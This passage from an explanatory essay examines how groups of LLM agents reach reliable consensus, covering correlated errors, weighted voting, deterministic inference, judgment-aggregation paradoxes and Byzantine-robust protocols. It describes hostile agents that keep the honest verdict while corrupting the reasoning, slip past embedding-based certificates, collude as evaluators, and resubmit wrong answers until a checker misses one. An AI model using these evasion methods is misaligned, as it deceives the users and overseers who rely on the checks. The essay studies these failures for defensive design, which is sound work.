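The cap on correlation also has the weakness that Chen identified, because limiting the correlation between pairs of agents cannot rule out a rare failure that affects the whole panel. He and Yu make the same point in their later paper. They simulated stronger correlations, and unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. But the simulation used the same kind of statistical model that predicted less than half of Chen's all-wrong rate, so the figures for intermediate correlations are probably too low.

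Diversity works best when the models are about equally good. Chen compared groups of three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed groups had an error correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for the repeated answers. They were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

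Groups of models with unequal accuracy did worse. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member. Two weak models can outvote a strong one, however different their errors are.

Changing the model does not help if the error comes from something else the agents share, such as the rules that caused the missed covenant thresholds. For the contract job, varying what the agents see may therefore be more useful. For example, two of the seven could receive the whole contract while the others use different text-splitting tools.

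### When the raters share the error

Shared errors also distort reputation scores when models do the rating. Kim and colleagues tested this by having models judge one another, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the same company as the judge. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had missed. An agent that scores its peers' answers with its own model, as in Self-Anchored Consensus, can make the same errors.

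Scoring agents by how often they agree with the group, as *EMS* does, makes this worse. Suppose five of the seven readers share a tool that drops the amendment in 10% of contracts, and they make no other mistakes. The other two use different tools and are each independently wrong 5% of the time. The five always form the majority, so they score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time. The other two are right 95% of the time but score no more than 86%, because they lose points whenever they correctly disagree with the five. Credence avoided this problem because its users checked the files themselves.

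Even with accurate scores, a weighted vote would pick the wrong fee when the tool drops the amendment. The formula for independent voters, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives each of the five a weight of 2.20 and each of the other two a weight of 2.94. The five therefore outweigh the two readers with the correct fee by 11.0 to 5.9.

Kohli tested both kinds of weighting on the panel of nine judges. One, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. The other weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right on three tests of reasoning about sentences and one of comparing chatbot replies.

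| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights estimated from agreement | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from known accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weights based on agreement lowered accuracy on one test and raised it slightly on another. Weights based on known accuracy made almost no difference. This suggests that better weights cannot make up for errors the judges share. It is only indirect evidence about reputation systems, because Kohli's judges did not build up scores over a series of jobs.

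Weights work better if they account for the overlap. If the operator counts the five readers that share a tool as one voter with a weight of 2.20, the other two outvote them when the tool fails. MiniRep similarly limits the total weight of agents running on the same model. That limit would not apply to five different models using the same text-splitting tool, so the operator also has to know which tools each agent uses.

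## Whether claims that are neither simply true nor false can be voted on

To count votes, weighted or not, a program has to identify which ones are for the same answer. This is easy when the question is about the annual fee but harder when it is about the rules for ending the contract. Suppose the supplier may end the contract once an invoice has stayed unpaid for thirty days after a written warning. One agent writes, "The supplier may end the contract if payment is late." Another writes, "Thirty days after a written warning, the supplier can terminate over an unpaid invoice." The second answer is right and the first is partly right. Comparing the two texts would show only that they differ, as it would for two correct answers in different words.

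### Why classical replicas have to match exactly

Classical replication depends on this kind of comparison. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, requires a replicated program's outputs to depend only on the requests it processes. Honest copies therefore produce identical outputs, and a copy whose output differs must be faulty. Castro and Liskov's machines match requests by their digests, short codes computed from the contents, so changing one character of a request gives a different digest.

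An ordinary program can easily break Schneider's rule. If each copy of a control program reads a sensor itself, two honest copies may read it at different moments and send different commands. Schneider's remedy has a client read the sensor and send the value to every copy as a request. A group of agents can do something similar by treating each agent's text as an input to a protocol that runs in code. All the honest programs then hold the same seven texts, but they still need a rule for deciding which texts agree.

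### Making a model repeat itself

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely next word, yet the same prompt can still produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced this to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of additions, a different order can slightly change the total. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens, or word pieces.

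Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, the same Qwen model gave identical outputs in all 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5%, which another team later reduced to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system with machine-checked proofs that neither batch size nor scheduling changes its results. *BlockLock* (2026) achieves the same by giving each request a fixed place in a batch of fixed shape. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that using separate graphics cards of the same type rarely prevents identical outputs.

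*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses repeatable outputs to check an operator that users don't trust. The operator signs each output, and anyone can challenge it for a set period. If someone does, a committee reruns the request on the same type of hardware and votes on whether the bytes match. One honest committee member is enough to notice a mismatch, but upholding an output takes two-thirds of the votes, so the system assumes that at least two-thirds of the voting stake is honest. A match shows that the named model produced the text from the given prompt, but not that the text is true.

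Exact matching therefore works for copies of one model with the same prompt, software and hardware. Seven such copies would all give the same explanation of the termination clause, including any mistake in it, so the last six would add no evidence. Different models would add some evidence, but they rarely choose the same words, so exact matching would rarely find agreement among them.

### Reducing the answer to a label

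The simplest fix is to ask a narrower question, such as "May the supplier end the contract over late payment?" Both agents above would answer yes, but their matching votes can hide a disagreement, and a client who reads "yes" doesn't learn about the warning or the thirty days. A third agent that understands the clause exactly as the second does might still answer no, because late payment alone is not enough. The vote would then show a disagreement between two agents that read the clause the same way.

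Shorter answers are easier to compare. Xu and Ounis (2026) tested this in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* by having agents assess eight climate claims in three formats. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the angle between that embedding and the centre of the honest answers. Hostile agents gave the same verdict as the honest ones but corrupted the reasoning.

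| Format | Typical honest answer | Honest answer at the 90th percentile | Typical hostile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 words of prose | 0.43 radians | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fixed fields, such as quantity and scope | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Up to six words | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Only the six-word format clearly separated the hostile answers from most of the honest ones. In that format, most honest answers were nearly identical strings, so a program could have compared them without an embedding. The test included only 16 hostile answers per format.

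### Voting claim by claim

A group could keep more of the answer by splitting it into several claims and voting on each. Suppose the supplier may end the contract today only if payment is overdue and the supplier has given a valid warning. Three honest agents vote as follows.

| | Is payment overdue? | Was the warning valid? | May the supplier end the contract today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | No |
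| Agent B | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the group, by majority vote, has accepted both conditions and rejected what follows from them. List and Pettit discuss the same pattern in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), using a court where three judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it and whether the defendant is liable. They prove that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can always give a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must handle any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and decide every claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone.

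The group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the two conditions for ending the contract and deduce the conclusion, which lets the supplier end it. Or it could vote only on the conclusion, which doesn't. Deducing the conclusion can even produce a result that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each employee rejects a different one of the three reasons for doing so, and therefore rejects the plan, but a majority accepts each reason, so the group would deduce that it should go ahead.

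A quorum of five out of seven offers some protection against contradictory results. For the group to accept both conditions but reject the conclusion, each of those three decisions needs five votes, or 15 in total. A consistent agent can cast at most two of the three votes, so seven consistent agents can supply only 14. But if one of the seven is a liar, it can cast all three, which brings the total to 15. If the conclusion depends on three conditions, the contradiction needs 20 votes and seven consistent agents can supply 21, so it can happen without a liar.

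*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. Agents that differ only in how strictly they read a contract might fit this pattern, but agents that miss different pages would not.

### Letting a model judge whether two texts agree

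Another repair keeps the full text and asks a model which answers mean the same thing. Consider three versions of the termination rule:

1. The supplier may end the contract if payment is late.
2. The supplier may end the contract if payment is still late after a written warning.
3. The supplier may end the contract if payment is still late thirty days after a written warning.

A judge that overlooks one missing detail will match the first text with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, because those differ by two details. Similarity is therefore not transitive, unlike exact equality, where two things equal to a third are always equal to each other.

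Without transitivity, the usual argument for quorums fails. Suppose two agents send the first text, three send the second and two send the third. The first and second texts together have five votes, which is a quorum, and so do the second and third. The two quorums share the three agents that sent the second text. All three are honest and voted only once, but their votes count towards both quorums. The group cannot tell whether it has agreed that a warning is optional or that the supplier must wait thirty days after one.

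The group can restore the argument by voting on one exact text. In He and Yu's model, every member receives the same proposal and evidence, and each vote identifies the proposal by its digest. An honest member that signs only one digest cannot support two conflicting texts. Each agent still has to judge whether the proposal is right, and the group can accept only wording that somebody has proposed.

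### What a certificate of shared meaning covers

Xu and Ounis built a system that certifies both a verdict and the reasons for it. In their main tests, ten agents, two of them hostile, judged whether the evidence supported each of 50 claims about climate. The software takes the most common verdict, which must have at least five votes, and looks for five or more supporters whose reasons are similar. Reasons count as similar if their embeddings lie within 0.65 radians, or about 37 degrees, of one member's embedding. The software combines these embeddings into one vector, rounds it and computes a digest, which five agents sign. If the reasons are too far apart, the agents can certify the verdict without them.

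The certificate proves that five different agents signed the digest, and that at least three of them are honest. If the software works as specified, the certificate also shows that the combined vector is close to the embeddings of the honest agents in the set. No theorem guarantees that close embeddings share a meaning, because that depends on the encoder, the trained model that produces them.

The encoder let most altered reasoning through. In a pilot with ten claims, hostile agents gave the honest verdict and cited real evidence but changed the argument. All the answers that quietly widened or narrowed a conclusion entered the certified set, as did 70–80% of those that substituted reasoning the evidence didn't support. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that a tenth of their answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre, farther out than the typical altered answer. A limit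 strict enough to exclude the altered answers would therefore have excluded many honest ones.

A much simpler test, which measures how many words an answer shares with the others, worked better than the encoder. Xu and Ounis compared the two on all 50 claims, at settings that wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers. The word test caught 38–80% of the altered answers, depending on the type of alteration, and the encoder caught 0–8%. The word test also gives the same result on every computer, while the encoder's numbers varied slightly between set-ups, enough to change a digest. But a lying agent can reuse the honest agents' words and change "after a written warning" to "before a written warning", an attack Xu and Ounis did not test.

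Similarity also caused a problem in the software, which accepted chains of similar texts without checking that one text was close to all the others. This happened in 5 of 73 certified sets. A chain of five texts could in theory span 149 degrees, although the widest real one spanned only 55.

Another flaw came from the tie-break rule rather than from meaning. On one claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. The two hostile agents voted with the three, which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the software issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes this.

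Certifying the reasons does not help a group reach more decisions. Xu and Ounis proved that, under rules strict enough to guarantee that the group reaches the honest agents' most common verdict, their system decides exactly the same cases as a certified majority vote. In one set of tests, both decided 72% of cases.

### Scoring the answers instead

A group can avoid comparing answers with one another by scoring each one and combining the scores. Jo and Park's system DecentLLMs, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, works this way. Worker agents each write an answer, and a separate group of evaluators gives every answer 0 to 20 points on each of five criteria:

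- consistency with known facts
- absence of invented facts
- adherence to the instructions
- consistency with the context
- sound logic

The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast protocol that stops a dishonest evaluator from sending different scores to different peers. For each answer, they compute the geometric median of the score lists, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The answer with the highest combined score wins, so the result is always a text that some agent wrote.

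On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park estimated that systems in which a leader's answer needs two-thirds or half of the votes would get 64 and 50. They did not run full versions of those systems, but assumed that the leader's answer would be the one about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the answers the evaluators ranked highest were more often correct than those they ranked nearer the middle.

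Jo and Park also tested the requirement that most evaluators be honest, using one question and eight honest evaluators. They added hostile evaluators that gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to the rest. A correct answer won with up to six hostile evaluators but lost with seven, although eight of the fifteen were still honest. The geometric median limits how far a minority can pull the result, but the limit loosens as the minority approaches half. In this example, if the published scores had simply been averaged, a correct answer would have won with up to five hostile evaluators.

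The hostile answer was also easy to spot, because Jo and Park created such answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. Subtler mistakes went undetected. With only one hostile evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0 out of 100, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6.

### Agreeing on a list of numbers

The geometric median can fall outside the range of the honest evaluators' scores. A stricter validity rule would require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which contains every weighted average of them. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved how many members exact agreement needs under this rule when message delays have a known limit:

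n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1),

where d is the number of entries in each vector. With one faulty agent, a group needs seven members to agree on five scores, and 1,002 members to agree on an embedding with 1,000 entries.

The reason is easiest to see with one liar and vectors of two numbers, which are points on a flat surface. Nobody knows which point is the liar's, so whichever point the group leaves out, the result must lie in the hull of the others. If three agents hold the corners of a triangle, leaving out one corner leaves the opposite side, and no point lies on all three sides, so three agents are too few. With three numbers, four agents are too few, because they may hold the corners of a triangular pyramid, and no point lies on all four faces. Each extra number allows one more corner, so the group needs one more agent.

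Settling each number separately doesn't avoid the problem, because numbers that are acceptable individually can be inconsistent together, as with the three linked claims. In Vaidya and Garg's example, three honest members each hold probabilities for three outcomes: (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). With one faulty member, the group may settle on 1/6 for every outcome. Each number is within the range of the honest members' values, but the three add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

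This requirement comes from the validity rule. A group of 3f + 1 can still agree on a whole embedding as a single item, but if the honest members start with different embeddings, strong unanimity doesn't restrict which one they adopt.

Even a point inside the hull may not correspond to anything true. Suppose one agent writes that the supplier may terminate over late payment, and another that the client may terminate over poor service. Both are right. A point between their embeddings could be closest to the sentence "The supplier may terminate over poor service", which is false, or it could be far from any sensible sentence. The hull also excludes few false answers when honest answers vary widely. In Xu and Ounis's data, altered answers lay inside it.

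### When a program can check the answer

The repairs so far involve comparing the agents' answers to decide which one to accept. If a trusted program can check each answer, the group doesn't need to compare them. For example, if the agents have to prove a theorem, the user can run each proof through a proof checker and accept the first one that passes, no matter how many agents sent something else. This works even if two correct proofs have no lines in common.

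With such a checker, a wrong answer does no more harm than silence. The group then needs only f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones, as it would if agents failed only by crashing. A group of seven can therefore succeed with six faulty agents, the number that Zheng and colleagues hoped to tolerate by weighing the agents' confidence.

Here, f includes every agent that fails to find a correct answer, honest or not. The group fails on questions that all its agents get wrong, so the all-wrong rate still limits it. If several users need the same answer, they also have to agree on one of the answers that pass, so the ordinary limits apply again.

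A language model's opinion cannot serve as the external validity check because two honest agents can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

### Where checkers stop

By 2026, machine-checked proofs covered whole pieces of working software, including *Vosti*'s inference engine and the database protocol that Burgelin and colleagues' coding agent designed. But a proof establishes only the specific property it states. *Vosti*'s proofs show that a model will repeat its output bit for bit, and they would still hold if every output were false.

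Tests cover only the cases someone chose to include. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the programs that passed the entry test failed on later inputs, so a user who took the first program to pass could easily have chosen a faulty one.

Checking claims against a source document is even less reliable. Code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the contract, but not that it supports the agent's claim. The hostile agents in Xu and Ounis's tests cited only real evidence, and comparing citations distinguished them from honest agents little better than chance. GPT-4o did better when asked to judge whether the evidence supported each answer, but at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, it still missed at least half of the altered ones.

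The checker also needs the right document. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover lost evidence if one undamaged route to it remained, but not if the same fault affected every route. A checker that receives the contract through the faulty text-splitting tool will approve the old fee.

Sometimes the specification itself is wrong. In an example from He and Yu, a request would let an account change a system that it could previously only inspect. This breaks the intended separation between parts of the system, but a checker that works perfectly will still approve the request if nobody wrote that separation into its rules. They conclude that passing a check makes an action safe only if the check captures everything that safety requires.

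A group of f + 1 agents is especially vulnerable to such gaps. A liar needs accomplices to win a vote, or honest agents that make the same mistake, but it can get a wrong answer past a checker by itself if it finds a gap, and it can keep trying. Suppose the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, independently of one another. If six faulty agents submit one wrong answer each, the chance that at least one passes is 6%. If they submit 100 each, the chance is 99.8%. Limiting the number of attempts therefore matters as much as limiting the number of faulty agents.

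For the termination question, a program could confirm the wording of the clause and count the days since the warning. If the contract doesn't define "written warning", the program could not decide whether an email counts as one. Two careful lawyers might disagree about that, and a vote among seven agents would show only which reading is more common among them.
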